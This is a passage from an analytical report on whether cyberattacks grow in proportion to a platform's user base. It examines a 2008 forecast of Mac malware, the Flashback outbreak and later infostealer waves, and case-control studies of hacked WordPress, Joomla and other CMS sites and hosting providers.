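A relatively small improvement in defence can, in theory, offset a huge increase in attempts. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) considers a target behind several independent defences, all of which an attacker must get past. If each of ten defences fails 43% of the time, one attempt in about 4,600 succeeds, and five attempts have about a one in 1,000 chance of at least one success. Each extra defence allows 2.3 times as many attempts for the same risk, so fifteen more would offset a rise from five attempts to more than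 a million.

That result assumes the attacker learns nothing. If every defence stays broken once the attacker has beaten it, 25 of these defences would fall after about 33 attempts on average. The defender then has to catch the attacker before the last defence falls and repair the damage. Lohn calculates that if 15 defences each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of spotting each attempt, 100,000 separate attackers would have less than a 5% chance of even one breach between them. Doubling the number of defences would cut that to about two in 100 million. The mathematics is sound, but few home users have 15 independent defences.

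### The owner's rules

A platform's owner has little influence over N but can influence every other term in the profit formula. The owner can make developers prove who they are (raising F), limit what programs may do (lowering p) or delay payments so that victims can cancel them (lowering v). People who stress gatekeeping therefore expect abuse to depend on the owner's rules, so that a strict platform with a billion users would be safer for each user than an open one with a million.

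The argument draws on Herley's point that an attack cannot scale if each attempt takes any additional money or effort. That is why some researchers have proposed charging a tiny amount for each email to stop spam. Removing malicious programs from a store has a similar effect, because after each removal the attacker needs a new account and new code.

Suppose an attacker must spend $2,000 to start again each time the platform's owner removes a malicious program. If the owner removes each program after 10,000 installs, each install costs the attacker 20 cents. An infected machine used to sell for 10 to 18 cents, so the attack loses money no matter how many users the platform has. If the owner removes each program only after 50,000 installs, the cost per install falls to four cents and the attack is profitable.

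But a larger platform makes the owner's job harder. If installs arrive twice as fast when the user base doubles, the owner has to find malicious programs in half the time to keep the attacker's costs the same. The owner can also screen only what is submitted for review, so a store can refuse an app but can't block a phishing email that a user opens on the same phone. The section on mobile app stores covers the record of app review, which tests this argument directly.

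### What the number of users still decides

People who favour the numbers view can accept the profit formula and point out that an attacker's potential gain grows with N. Carlini and colleagues, who use almost the same formula, write that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for a program with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so popular software still pays better. (They expect AI to change this by making exploits for obscure software cheaper.) RuMarket fits their account, since all 89 of the exploits that Allodi identified there attacked software from Microsoft, Oracle or Adobe, which ran on most people's computers. The number of users probably determined which exploits were worth writing, though price may have determined which of them criminals used.

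Herley's density argument can also support the numbers view. If a fraudster can't tell who uses a platform, a tenfold rise in its user base makes profitable targets ten times denser in the general population. Herley's figures for a tenfold fall in density then apply in reverse, so the fraudster approaches 15 times as many people and finds 24 times as many victims. That implies an exponent b of about 1.2 for attacks and 1.4 for victims.

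### What this view predicts

The profit formula shows when one attacker can make money, but it doesn't give a single value of b, because the total number of attacks also depends on how many attackers join in. If each attacker tries every user, they split the takings, and new attackers keep joining until nobody makes a profit, the number of attackers is Npv / (F + Nc). With the figures from the first example, a platform of 500,000 users supports one attacker, two million users support two or three, and 200 million support almost five. The number never exceeds five, because with five attackers the cost of the attempts alone would equal the takings.

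Between 500,000 and two million users, total attempts rise tenfold, so b is about 1.7. Between two million and 200 million, b is about 1.15, and it keeps falling towards 1. On these assumptions, the risk to each user rises quickly while a platform is young and then levels off.

Other assumptions give a lower b. If a fixed number of fraudsters can each work on only 20 people a day, b is zero until more fraudsters join. If mass attackers reuse one exploit for years, as the work-averse model predicts, b would stay close to 1.

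The two views therefore partly agree about b and differ more over k, the factor that covers everything except the number of users. On the profit view, k varies so much between platforms and over time that a forecast based on users alone would often be badly wrong.

The two views also differ on timing. If attackers respond only to user numbers, attacks should begin at a similar size on different platforms. On the profit view, they begin at F / (pv − c) users, which could be 10,000 on one platform and 10 million on another. A wave of attacks could also start in a month when the number of users hardly changes, because someone began selling a cheap exploit or found a new way to cash out.

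Rival platforms of equal size offer the clearest test, because the numbers view predicts roughly equal abuse on each. Suppose two platforms have a million users each, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds on the first but only one in 2,000 on the second. With the other figures from the example unchanged, attacking the first earns $20,000 and attacking the second loses $5,000. A twofold difference in defence would be enough to send all the attackers to the first platform.

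## A past forecast: when malware would reach the Mac

In January 2008 the Mac had about 5% of the computer market and, as the blogger Gruber pointed out, almost no malware. That year Adam O'Donnell, then at the security company Cloudmark, calculated that criminals would take an interest in the Mac once it made up one-sixth of all computers (O'Donnell 2008). Few people who argue that attackers follow users have given a number, and enough time has passed to check his.

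### The calculation

O'Donnell imagined criminals who want to infect as many computers as possible and must choose between attacking Windows and the Mac. In this model, every Windows computer runs antivirus software that stops a fraction d of attacks, while no Mac runs any. An infected computer of either kind is worth the same amount, v.

If f is the share of computers that aren't Macs, attacking Windows earns (1 − d)fv and attacking Macs earns (1 − f)v. The two are equal when

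(1 − d) f = 1 − f

The value v cancels, and f is 1/(2 − d), so the Mac's share at the switching point is (1 − d)/(2 − d).

O'Donnell set d, the share of attacks that antivirus software stops, at 80%. Suppose there are 500 Windows computers and 100 Macs. The software protects 400 of the Windows computers, so a criminal can infect the other 100, which equals the number of Macs. The switching point is therefore a Mac share of 100 in 600, or 16.7%. If the software stops 93% of attacks, a criminal can infect only seven of every 100 Windows computers, and seven Macs are enough to match them. The switching point drops to seven in 107, or 6.5%.

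| Attacks that Windows antivirus stops | Mac share at which criminals switch |
|---|---|
| 70% | 23.1% |
| 80% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93% | 6.5% |
| 99.7% | 0.3% |

Using 93% instead of 80% changes the forecast date by many years. In November 2008, the Mac accounted for 8.87% of visits to a large sample of websites, Fortune (2008) reported. A forecaster who had chosen 93% would have concluded that the Mac was already past the threshold, while one who had chosen 80% could still have been waiting in 2026, when worldwide estimates of the Mac's share ran from about 9.5% to 16%.

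The right value for d is also unclear, because some Windows users run no antivirus software. If three-quarters of Windows users run a product that stops 93% of attacks, the effective d is about 70% and the threshold rises to 23%. A writer on FutureFive complained in 2009 that O'Donnell was using game theory to justify "an arbitrary figure", but found the economic reasoning behind it strong.

### False alarms, then Flashback

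Analysts had been predicting a wave of Mac malware since at least 2004, according to Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011), but it repeatedly did not come. Virus Bulletin's *The great Mac debate* (2006) reported that the security company Sophos found no Mac malware among the most common threats of early 2006. In autumn 2010, Sophos was still seeing only one or two attacks a week on Macs, compared with tens of thousands a day on Windows PCs, Fortune reported in 2011.

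That gap is too wide for proportional growth. Even 10,000 attacks a day on Windows would be 35,000 times the Mac's two a week, while Windows PCs outnumbered Macs by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. With the same k for both platforms, b would have to be at least 3.5. Criminals were not bothering with Macs, as the claim about a minimum size predicts.

Mac malware increased in 2011. A fake antivirus program called MacDefender tricked Mac users into handing over credit card numbers. In May, Krebs on Security (2011) described a kit, marketed as the first of its kind for the Mac, that let buyers build their own password-stealing programs. Aquilino's *Flashback OS X malware* reports that by the end of the year researchers were finding a new Mac malware family or variant almost every week.

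Flashback was the first large outbreak. The antivirus company ESET began detecting it in September 2011, when it was disguised as an update to Adobe's Flash Player. Infections rose sharply in March 2012, after its makers started using a flaw in Java, software that lets the same program run on different operating systems. At its peak, Flashback had infected about 700,000 Macs. Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* estimated that 17% of Mac users was roughly 10 million people. That implies about 60 million Macs, so Flashback infected a little over 1% of them.

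BredoLab, a network of hijacked Windows computers that the authorities broke up in 2010, had included 30 million machines, according to TechRadar's *Macs and malware*. That is 43 times Flashback's total, which again exceeds the ratio of Windows PCs to Macs.

The Java flaw was not a secret. Oracle, which maintains Java, had already fixed it, but Apple distributed its own version of Java and had to issue its own fix. Securelist's *OS X Mass Exploitation*, from Kaspersky, gives the dates:

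- 15 February 2012: Oracle releases its patch.
- 10 March: the first attacks using the flaw appear.
- 3 April: Apple releases its patch, 48 days after Oracle's.

For more than three weeks, criminals were using a published flaw that Mac owners had no patch for. Scientific American dates the two patches to January and 12 April, which would make the delay even longer. In the profit formula, the delay made the attack cheaper to prepare and more likely to succeed, and it had nothing to do with how many people owned Macs.

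But the delay can't be the whole explanation. By Kaspersky's dates, Apple had taken more than five months to fix another Java flaw in 2008 and 2009, and no comparable outbreak followed. Flashback's makers also made money by redirecting victims' web searches to collect advertising revenue, which was simpler than bank fraud because it didn't require money mules. Krebs on Security (2013) first suspected that Flashback's author belonged to forums where people trade tricks for manipulating search results, and it traced the apparent author to online forums.

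### What O'Donnell got wrong

O'Donnell's own explanation was that antivirus software had become better than he had assumed, as he told Andy Greenberg of Forbes for an April 2012 article that appears on MacSurfer. In a test that March, the best product detected 99.7% of 300,000 malware samples and the worst 93.1%. Greenberg put 93.1% into the equation and got a market share of 6.5%, which the Mac, by then at 11%, had passed years before.

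This correction probably makes the forecast too early instead of too late. If antivirus software was already that good in 2008, criminals should have turned to Macs then, but they waited until 2011. The best product's score gives a threshold of 0.3%, so desktop Linux, with a share of 1% to 2%, should also have been under attack. Laboratory scores also overstate how well antivirus software works, because criminals keep altering their files. In May 2026, none of 72 antivirus engines detected any of three Mac malware samples a week after someone uploaded them for testing.

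O'Donnell also conceded that he had left out the effort of learning to attack a new system and had treated every computer as equally valuable. Leaving out the learning effort probably matters more for the timing. Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that Windows malware had its own tools, markets and shared knowledge, which take time to build elsewhere. Antti Tikkanen of the security company F-Secure said there was no real market for Mac malware, so each attacker had to write their own tools. Rik Farrow, the editor of ;login: (2012), disagreed, because two contacts had told him privately that an active market existed. Any Mac market in 2012 was probably much smaller than the Windows one. Eight years later, *SourceFinder* (2020) counted about a tenth as many public collections of malware source code for the Mac as for Windows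 or Linux.

Better inputs would not fix a deeper problem with O'Donnell's model. It assumes that criminals attack either Windows or the Mac, so they should all abandon Windows once the Mac passes the threshold. But real criminals can attack both, and those who already make money from Windows will add Macs as soon as the extra income covers the extra work. The quality of Windows antivirus software matters only if attacking Macs takes time away from something more profitable. Otherwise, the date malware reaches the Mac would depend on the number of Macs and the work needed to attack them.

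### Waves since 2012

F-Secure had argued that opportunist "bubble economies" produced Mac malware in fits and starts. The later record looks a lot like that, and Flashback did not begin a steady rise.

The next boom was in adware, which makes money by showing people unwanted advertisements. The antivirus company Malwarebytes detected 11.0 threats per Mac and 5.8 per Windows PC in 2019, according to PC Gamer's *Macs now twice as likely to get infected by adware than PCs*. The Mac figure had been 4.8 a year earlier. Malwarebytes's total Mac detections rose by more than 400%, but it had also gained Mac customers, as SecureMac's *Is Mac malware really outpacing Windows malware?* noted. Detections per Mac rose only 2.3-fold while the total rose at least fivefold, so the number of Macs it monitored must have roughly doubled.

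Infostealers came next. These programs copy a victim's saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. The infections analysed in *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023) were essentially all on Windows, but infostealers were the most common type of new Mac malware in both 2024 and 2025, according to *The Mac Malware of 2025* (Wardle, 2026). Most developers rent them out and leave the distribution to customers. When the leading one, Atomic macOS Stealer, vanished in 2025, rivals quickly moved in and cut their prices, according to the Mac security company Moonlock (2025). The price of an entry-level stealer fell from $3,000 to $1,000 a month, according to MacTech (2025).

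Criminals usually get these programs onto a Mac by persuading its owner to help. A web page announces a fault and offers a command to paste into Terminal, the Mac's text-command window. Apple added a warning against this in 2026, and within weeks attackers were using a different built-in program that didn't trigger it. (Some now spread Mac malware through agent skills, add-on packages for AI agents.)

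How fast Mac malware has grown depends on what one counts. Moonlock recorded 17% more stealer variants in 2025 and 67% more variants of backdoors, which give an attacker lasting control of a machine. *Mac Security 360* (2026), from the device-management company Jamf, reports that the Mac's market share grew 16.4% in 2025. If market share stands in for users, the exponent b is about 1.0 for stealers and 3.4 for backdoors.

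Moonlock (2026) reports that people submitted about 40% more distinct malicious Mac files to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. But many stealers generate a new file for almost every infection, which inflates that count. On the Macs that Moonlock protects, adware made up about 65% of detections and stealers 1.7%.

Comparisons with Windows are also inconsistent. Surfshark (2026) recorded nearly six times as many detections per Windows user as per Mac user between January and July, whereas Malwarebytes found a higher rate on Macs. With equal k, Surfshark's figures put b at roughly 2, and Malwarebytes' put it below 1. The two companies have different customers and may distinguish malware from nuisance software differently. Surfshark's Mac count also fell from 60,000 in *Windows users, beware* (2025) to about 31,000 in 2026, while other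 companies reported rapid growth. The reports may cover slightly different numbers of months, but that would explain only a small part of the drop.

The long quiet period followed by regular attacks supports the idea that a platform must reach some minimum size before attackers target it regularly. After that, new ways of making money explain the timing better than market share does, since fake antivirus software, search fraud, adware and stealers each brought a new wave of attacks. The recent stealers also follow the value of what people keep on their computers. Moonlock found that attackers concentrated on software developers and cryptocurrency owners, and the operators of one stealer, notnullOSX, accept only targets with more than $10,000 in cryptocurrency. Value is the more plausible explanation for the latest wave, but it isn't established, because nobody has separated its effect from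 the growth in the number of Macs over the same years.

### Making the forecast again

O'Donnell's equation can take in both of his omissions. Let r be the value of an infected Mac relative to an infected Windows PC. Let s be the cost of switching, expressed as the share of all computers a criminal would have to infect to pay for it. The threshold becomes

Mac share = (1 − d + s) / (1 − d + r)

With d at 80%, no switching cost and Macs worth twice as much as Windows PCs, the threshold falls from 16.7% to 9.1%. If Macs are worth half as much, it rises to 28.6%. With d at 93%, equal values and a switching cost of 5%, the threshold is 11.2%, almost exactly the share that Greenberg gave for 2012. That match proves nothing, because nobody had measured the relative value of Macs or the switching cost, and adjusting those two numbers can make the formula fit any date. A forecaster who tried a reasonable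 range of values in 2008 would have found that the outbreak could come at almost any time.

Switching costs can also fall after a forecast is made. Moonlock reports that many campaigns in early 2026 ran Mac and Windows versions side by side, with the same servers and operators. In one, a single server sent each victim the version that fitted their computer. For gangs like these, the switching cost s is close to zero, so they have little reason to choose between platforms.

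Even the Mac's market share is hard to pin down. Kaspersky put it at "over 5%" for 2011, Scientific American at roughly 7% in 2012 and Greenberg at 11%. In early 2011, another count of web traffic found between 11.7% and 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries. Depending on the source, O'Donnell's threshold was either far off or already met in some countries.

The 2026 figures also vary. The research firm IDC estimated that Apple shipped 9.5% of new PCs in the third quarter (Mendes, 2026). Pupuweb (2026) reported that the Mac made up about 12.2% of computers in February, based on web traffic, with another 16.6% unidentified. The encyclopedia article *Usage share of operating systems* put the Mac's share at 16%.

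Market share can also rise while sales fall. Apple's share of shipments rose by a percentage point over the year to that quarter even though it shipped 11% fewer Macs, because the whole market shrank by 20%. The number of Macs in use matters more to attackers deciding whether to write a Mac version of their malware, and in 2012 it was about 60 million, regardless of which market share estimate is right.

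## Websites and content management systems

Websites are a better test than Windows and the Mac of whether the biggest platform draws more than its share of attacks, because many rival programs do the same job on the same kinds of rented server. Windows and the Mac are only two systems, and they differ in price, in security and in who buys them. WordPress is by far the most widely used content management system (CMS). *Mistrust Plugins You Must* (Sridhar, Fuller and colleagues, 2023) puts its share at over 37% of all websites and over 63% of those that use a CMS.

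Criminals who break into a small company's website often care more about its address than its contents. They may add a phishing page, because services that rate websites are less likely to flag an established site. They may also exploit its search ranking. *A scientific approach to fighting web-based cybercrime* (Moore, 2016) describes search-redirection attacks, in which the hacked server shows search engines the original page with drug names added. People who click through from a search for those drugs are sent to an unlicensed pharmacy, while everyone else, including the owner, sees the normal page. Of 1.6 million results that Moore and his colleagues collected for drug-related searches, 39% redirected visitors this way.

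### Comparing hacked sites with ordinary ones

Marie Vasek, John Wadleigh and Tyler Moore studied which websites are most at risk of being hacked. Criminals hack only a small fraction of sites in any month, so watching a random sample would have taken too long. The researchers instead used a case-control design, a method from medicine. To study smoking and lung cancer, for example, a researcher can compare how many people smoked in a group with the disease (the cases) and a group without it (the controls). Here the cases were hacked sites, the controls were ordinary sites, and the researchers compared how many in each group ran a particular CMS.

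The result of such a study is an odds ratio. Take some invented figures:

| | Hacked sites | Ordinary sites |
|---|---|---|
| Run the CMS | 300 | 100 |
| Don't run it | 700 | 900 |

The formula for the odds ratio, from Moore's *Case-control studies and cybercrime*, multiplies the two numbers on one diagonal of the table and divides by the product of the other two, which gives (300 × 900) / (100 × 700), or about 3.9. If the researcher had collected twice as many ordinary sites, the second column would read 200 and 1,800, and the result would still be about 3.9. So the method works even though the researcher decides how many cases and controls to include, but that choice means it can't show how often criminals hack sites overall. When hacking is rare, an odds ratio of 3.9 means that a site with the CMS is about 3.9 times as likely to be hacked as a site without it.

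*Tracking How Cybercriminals Compromise Websites to Sell Counterfeit Goods* (Wadleigh, 2015) describes two sets of cases and one set of controls. The first set of cases came from seven weeks of phishing reports, starting in November 2012, which covered 29,682 domains and imitations of 1,098 brands. The second came from 14 months of searches for 218 drug-related terms, which found about 11,000 domains that redirected visitors to pharmacies. The controls were 210,496 addresses drawn at random from the complete list of .com domains. The researchers identified each site's CMS from a tag that many systems leave in the page's code, or from characteristic folder names.

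These are the odds ratios that Moore reports, each relative to a site with no CMS:

| System | Search redirection | Phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Joomla | 23.82 | 7.05 |
| WordPress | 17.08 | 4.41 |
| Drupal | 6.56 | 0.78 |
| TYPO3 | 4.20 | 0.14 |
| Zen Cart | 2.35 | 4.80 |
| Blogger | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Homestead | 0.16 | 0.04 |

In an earlier version of the study, Vasek and Moore (2014, *Replication data for: Identifying Risk Factors for Webserver Compromise*) also ran logistic regressions, which estimate how the odds of compromise change with several features at once. The odds rose with a CMS's market share, which is some of the most direct evidence that attackers follow users.

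But some systems were riskier than WordPress, the largest. Joomla had far fewer sites, yet a Joomla site was 1.6 times as likely to host phishing and 1.4 times as likely to redirect visitors. Zen Cart, a niche program for online shops, was also slightly above WordPress for phishing. Much of the link between market share and risk must therefore come from the gap between the two biggest names, WordPress and Joomla, and the systems at the bottom of the table. Two of those, Blogger and Homestead, are hosted services, where one company runs the software and customers can't install whatever code they like. Moore notes that the systems with lower odds were both less popular and less customizable. With so few systems to compare, it is hard to say which property protects them.

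The redirection figures also depend heavily on the control group. Attackers who want search traffic hack sites that rank well in search results, whereas many random .com addresses lead to placeholder pages that no search would return. Wadleigh's thesis avoids this problem with a second sample, collected from searches for 25 luxury brands in June and July 2015. About 10% of the 44,655 results redirected to shops that seemed to sell counterfeits, and he compared those with the other results of the same searches.

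WordPress's odds ratio in that sample was 2.05, far below 17 and lower than Joomla's (2.54) and Drupal's (3.80). These estimates are less precise than they look, because the results came from only 8,518 web addresses and one hacked site could appear many times. Still, when the controls are sites that attackers might plausibly have chosen, most of WordPress's extra risk disappears.

### Old versions and what happens after a break-in

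Vasek and Moore found, to their surprise, that servers running outdated versions of WordPress were less likely to have been hacked than servers running recent ones. They present evidence that this may be because few sites still use any one old version, so an exploit for it reaches fewer victims.

Wadleigh found the same thing for plugins. He could identify the version of 19 popular WordPress plugins, and for 14 of them the up-to-date copies had the higher rate of compromise. A few examples:

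| Plugin | Hacked, up to date | Hacked, outdated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WP-Table Reloaded | 48% | 25% | 2.83 |
| Contact Form 7 | 34% | 24% | 1.58 |
| NextGEN Gallery | 29% | 31% | 0.95 |
| WooCommerce | 24% | 29% | 0.77 |

The percentages are so high because the researchers deliberately included thousands of hacked sites in the sample. In every statistically significant difference, the up-to-date copies did worse. His smaller 2015 sample had too little data to tell either way.

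Updates made after a break-in can't explain much of why hacked sites looked well maintained. *Hacking is not random* (Vasek, 2014) reports that owners later updated under 5% of hacked WordPress sites. Perhaps people update the sites they actively use. Such sites probably rank higher in searches and are worth more to an attacker, in which case profit would explain the pattern as well as the size of the user base does.

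Even so, this is good evidence that attacks grow with user numbers. An old version has more published flaws than a new one, so it should be easier to attack. If user numbers are the explanation, the new version had enough extra potential victims to outweigh that.

Updating after a break-in seems to help. Vasek found that criminals returned to updated sites about half as often as to the others, though owners who update may also be better at removing what the attacker left behind. In an experiment Moore describes, researchers sent the owners and hosting companies of sites spreading malware a detailed report, a minimal report or nothing. After 16 days, 62%, 49% and 45% of the sites were clean, respectively, and the small difference between the minimal report and no report could have been chance.

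Slow clean-up also inflates counts of hacked sites. If criminals hack sites on two systems equally often, but owners on one take twice as long to notice and clean up, a survey on any given day will find twice as many hacked sites on that system.

### Nine in ten cleaned-up sites

Sucuri, a company that cleans hacked websites, reported in its *Hacked Website Report 2018* (2019) that WordPress accounted for 90% of the sites it cleaned that year. ITPro's *90% of hacked CMS sites in 2018 were powered by WordPress* (2019) compared this with WordPress's market share of roughly 60%.

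Odds of 90 to 10 are 9, and odds of 60 to 40 are 1.5. Dividing one by the other gives 6, so a WordPress site would seem to run about six times the risk of a site on another system. The figures for the year before make that hard to believe:

| System | Share of cleaned sites, 2017 | Share of cleaned sites, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress | 83% | 90% |
| Joomla | 13.1% | 4.3% |
| Magento | 6.5% | 4.6% |
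| Drupal | 1.6% | 3.7% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because some servers hold more than one system. By the same calculation, WordPress's relative odds in 2017 were 3.3. They nearly doubled in a year when WordPress's market share barely moved, according to ITPro. Joomla's share of cleaned sites fell by two-thirds. Sucuri knew of no mass infection that could have caused these changes, and it warned that the numbers mainly reflect who its customers are.

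Differences in who hires Sucuri could produce the 90% on their own. For example, if 600,000 of a million CMS sites run WordPress and criminals hack 2% of the sites on every platform each year, they hack 12,000 WordPress sites and 8,000 others. If 6% of the owners of the hacked WordPress sites hire Sucuri and 1% of the other owners do, the company cleans 720 WordPress sites and 80 others, so WordPress accounts for 90% of its cleanups.

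A sixfold difference in who calls for help is large, but hosted services such as Weebly explain part of it, because their users have no server of their own to clean. If half of the 400,000 other sites were hosted this way and never needed Sucuri, a threefold difference would be enough for the rest.

In another sample, by contrast, WordPress was underrepresented. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Emptying the Phishtank*, from about spring 2022, took verified phishing pages from a public list and identified the software behind them. WordPress ran 46% of the pages built on a CMS but over 60% of all CMS sites, so a WordPress site was only a little over half as likely to appear in the sample as a site on another CMS. The article instead compares the 46% with WordPress's 43% share of all websites, which is the wrong baseline because it includes sites without a CMS. The sample has its own bias, because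 a criminal can open an account on Google Sites and put up a phishing page without hacking anyone, which inflates the other systems' share.

Two reasonable-looking samples therefore give WordPress relative risks of about 0.6 and 6. The more careful case-control study found that WordPress had a higher risk than Drupal and a lower risk than Joomla for both phishing and search redirection.

### Plugins as platforms of their own

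Sucuri calls plugins with known and unknown flaws the main way attackers get into WordPress sites. Only 36.7% of the hacked WordPress sites it cleaned in 2018 had an outdated core program, compared with 87.5% of the hacked Joomla sites. Joomla could not update itself automatically. An exploit for a plugin works only on sites that run that plugin, so the plugin's install base may matter more to attackers than WordPress's.

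Ruohonen (2018), in *A Demand-Side Viewpoint to Software Vulnerabilities in WordPress Plugins*, tested whether people find more flaws in widely installed plugins. He collected 1,657 plugins, about 3% of the more than 55,000 then available, with a total of 2,629 reported flaws. (The paper says about 5%, which is the number of flaws, not plugins, divided by 55,000.) Only about a quarter of the 1,657 had more than one reported flaw. Other things equal, a plugin with over 100,000 installs was 44.5 percentage points more likely to have several flaws than one with under 100 installs.

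The exponent, though, is tiny. Ruohonen's other regression implies that the largest plugins had 2.3 times as many reported flaws as the smallest, with more than 1,000 times the installs, so b for reported flaws is no more than about 0.12 in his sample. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because he included only plugins with at least one reported flaw, and most small plugins have none.

Ruohonen later repeated the test with Ramadan on a much bigger collection of 381,993 packages of reusable code in PHP, the language WordPress is written in (Ruohonen and Ramadan, 2025, *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security*). Only 777 of the packages, or 0.2%, had a reported flaw. Those 777 were more popular on average than the rest, which Ruohonen and Ramadan take as support for the idea that popular software is less secure.

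The rest of their evidence is mixed:

- A regression on seven measures, including installs and the number of developers who had marked a package as interesting, explained only 4.5% of the variation in reported flaws.
- The coefficient on installs was negative. With the other measures held constant, packages with more installs had slightly fewer reported flaws. This may only mean that the measures of popularity rise together, so the regression can't tell which of them deserves the credit.
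- They also trained three kinds of program to pick out the packages with flaws. The number of releases, which isn't a measure of popularity, gave a best score of 79%, where 50% is guessing. Adding all six popularity measures separately raised it to 84%. But when they combined the six into one popularity score, the best result got worse for all three kinds of program.

They tried to replicate a 2018 study of Java packages by Siavvas and colleagues, which looked only at correlations and concluded that popularity is not a reliable indicator of security. They state in the abstract that the hypothesis holds, but in the conclusion they leave the verdict to the reader. "Not reliable" seems the better description of both data sets.

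These figures count reported flaws, not attacks. Flaws are reported when somebody looks for them, and people look harder at popular code. Organisations that fund security audits of free software use popularity to choose projects, so audits will keep adding to the count for popular packages. The 381,216 packages without a reported flaw are not necessarily safe. As Symantec's records of mass attacks showed, criminals use only a few of the flaws they could.

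Wadleigh's data come closer, because they link plugins to hacked sites. A WordPress site with at least one of the 50 most common plugins had 22% higher odds of compromise than one with none, and a Joomla site with a common extension had 54% higher odds. With ten or more of the plugins, the odds for WordPress doubled. But which of the 50 plugins a site used mattered far more than whether it used any. The contact-form plugin MM Forms Community raised the odds 26-fold, although the margin of error runs from 5 to 634. Dynamic Content Gallery raised them sevenfold, with a much narrower margin, while sites with IE SiteMode had 92% lower odds.

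### Malicious plugins

Some plugins are harmful from the start. Sridhar and colleagues searched the nightly backups of 410,122 WordPress sites, going back to 2012, with a program that looks for 14 kinds of malicious behaviour. They found 47,337 malicious plugins on 24,931 sites, or 6.1% of the sites searched. The program checks for compromise directly, so the count doesn't depend on anyone reporting an attack. But the sample covers only customers of one backup company, who may be more careful than most site owners.

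Site owners had downloaded 3,685 of the malicious plugins from legitimate marketplaces. Some 8,525 were "nulled" plugins, pirated copies of paid products that criminals give away with malware inside. More than 40,000 had been harmless until malware already on the site spread to them. These groups overlap. The number of malicious plugins is therefore a poor measure of attacks, because one malicious plugin can infect others on the same site, and a single break-in is then counted several times. Counting affected sites avoids this problem.

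Criminals also exploited the marketplaces' popularity rankings. Some bought the code of a popular free plugin, added malware and waited for sites to update automatically. Browser extensions have been attacked in the same way.

Infected sites are valuable to the attackers who control them, partly because the owners rarely notice. Owners tried to clean up only 10.8% of the infected sites, and 94% of the sites still had malicious plugins at the end of the study. Over 91% of the nulled plugins contained a password check that kept rival attackers out. This suggests that criminals compete for the same sites, as they would if newcomers kept joining until little profit was left.

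### Size and effort among hosting providers

Most small sites use shared hosting, where one server holds many customers' sites. The provider controls much of the software, so comparing providers gives a rough idea of how much defence matters relative to size.

*Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Van Goethem and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,259 shared-hosting providers. It scanned a sample of up to 500 domains at each provider for 15 signs of care, such as patched software and secure settings, and grouped these statistically into four kinds of security effort. It then counted each provider's domains that appeared in phishing and malware reports in the second half of 2016. About 49,000 domains appeared in the phishing reports, or roughly one in 2,300 of all domains on shared hosting. Twice as many appeared in the malware reports.

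| | Phishing | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by size alone | 71% | 71% |
| Variation explained by size and security effort | 76% | 74% |
| Share of the remainder that security effort explains | 19% | 10% |

The paper's headline figures of 19% and 10% are shares of only the variation that size leaves unexplained. Security effort explains another five percentage points of the total variation for phishing and three for malware.

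Security still matters. At the same size, the tenth of providers with the best web-application security had about a quarter as much phishing as the worst tenth. Size explains much more because providers differ so much in size, with a median of about 10,000 domains and a maximum of 33 million. If they had differed only fourfold in size, security would have mattered about as much. So when a platform's user base grows modestly, changes in its security may affect attacks as much as the growth does.

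Their results don't necessarily contradict the finding that criminals hack outdated software less, even though web-application security includes having a patched CMS. Their scale counted a hidden version number as patched and gave the top score to sites with no CMS, so a provider whose customers mostly don't use WordPress would score well. The first case-control study also found that sites without a CMS were safer than WordPress sites. Their survey found that 35% of CMS installations on shared hosting were out of date, close to the 36.7% among the hacked WordPress sites that Sucuri cleaned two years later. The two samples differ in many ways, but comparing them gives no evidence that running an old version of WordPress itself made much difference.

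Hosting providers only partly determine how well a site is secured. The choice of provider explained 20% of the differences between sites in web-application security and 27% in server security, but under 8% in the kinds of security that depend on the site's owner. In the earlier study of hosting and phishing, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found less abuse at providers that charged more, after allowing for differences between countries. They concluded that high counts of phishing mostly reflect the structure of the industry, and that careless providers had surprisingly little influence on the total.

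### What b comes out at

The hosting data give the most straightforward estimate. The regression on size alone implies that a provider with ten times as many domains and ten times as many shared internet addresses has 8.9 times as much phishing and 7.8 times as much malware, so b is about 0.95 for phishing and 0.89 for malware. When the model also includes security effort, b is 1.07 for phishing and 0.87 for malware.

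The odds ratios also give an estimate of b for the CMSs. If two systems have the same k, the ratio of their risks per site equals the ratio of their sizes raised to the power b − 1. Suppose WordPress had ten times as many sites as Joomla. For phishing, a WordPress site had 0.63 times the odds of a Joomla site, so 10^(b−1) = 0.63 and b would be 0.80.

Estimating b from Sucuri's figures also requires an assumption about how the rest of the market is divided. Treating everything other than WordPress as a single rival with 40% of the market gives b = 5.4, which is implausibly high. The other systems are separate targets, and an attacker needs different exploits for each. If that 40% were split evenly among 20 systems, Sucuri's figures would give a b of about 1.5, and the SANS figures would give about 0.8.

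| Comparison | b |
|---|---|
| Hosting providers, phishing | 0.95 to 1.07 |
| Hosting providers, malware | 0.87 to 0.89 |
| WordPress and Joomla: phishing, pharmacies, counterfeits | 0.80, 0.86, 0.91 |
| WordPress and Drupal: phishing, pharmacies, counterfeits | 1.75, 1.42, 0.73 |
| WordPress and 20 small systems, Sucuri | 1.5 |
| WordPress and 20 small systems, SANS | 0.8 |

The tenfold size ratio is only a round number, and a smaller ratio would move each WordPress estimate further from 1. With a ratio of six, for instance, the highest Drupal figure would be almost 2.

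The hosting estimates are the most stable, but they test a weaker claim. Criminals looking for sites to hack mostly don't care which company hosts them, so a provider with twice as many sites should have about twice as many hacked ones. The CMS comparisons test whether sharing the same software attracts attackers, and their results conflict. Comparing WordPress with Drupal gives a b of 1.75 in one sample and 0.73 in another, although WordPress was much larger in both. Something other than size must have changed, such as the attackers' methods or the kinds of site each system was running. This evidence puts b for websites between 0.7 and 1.8, and an estimate close to 1 fits the widest range of data.

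## Mobile app stores

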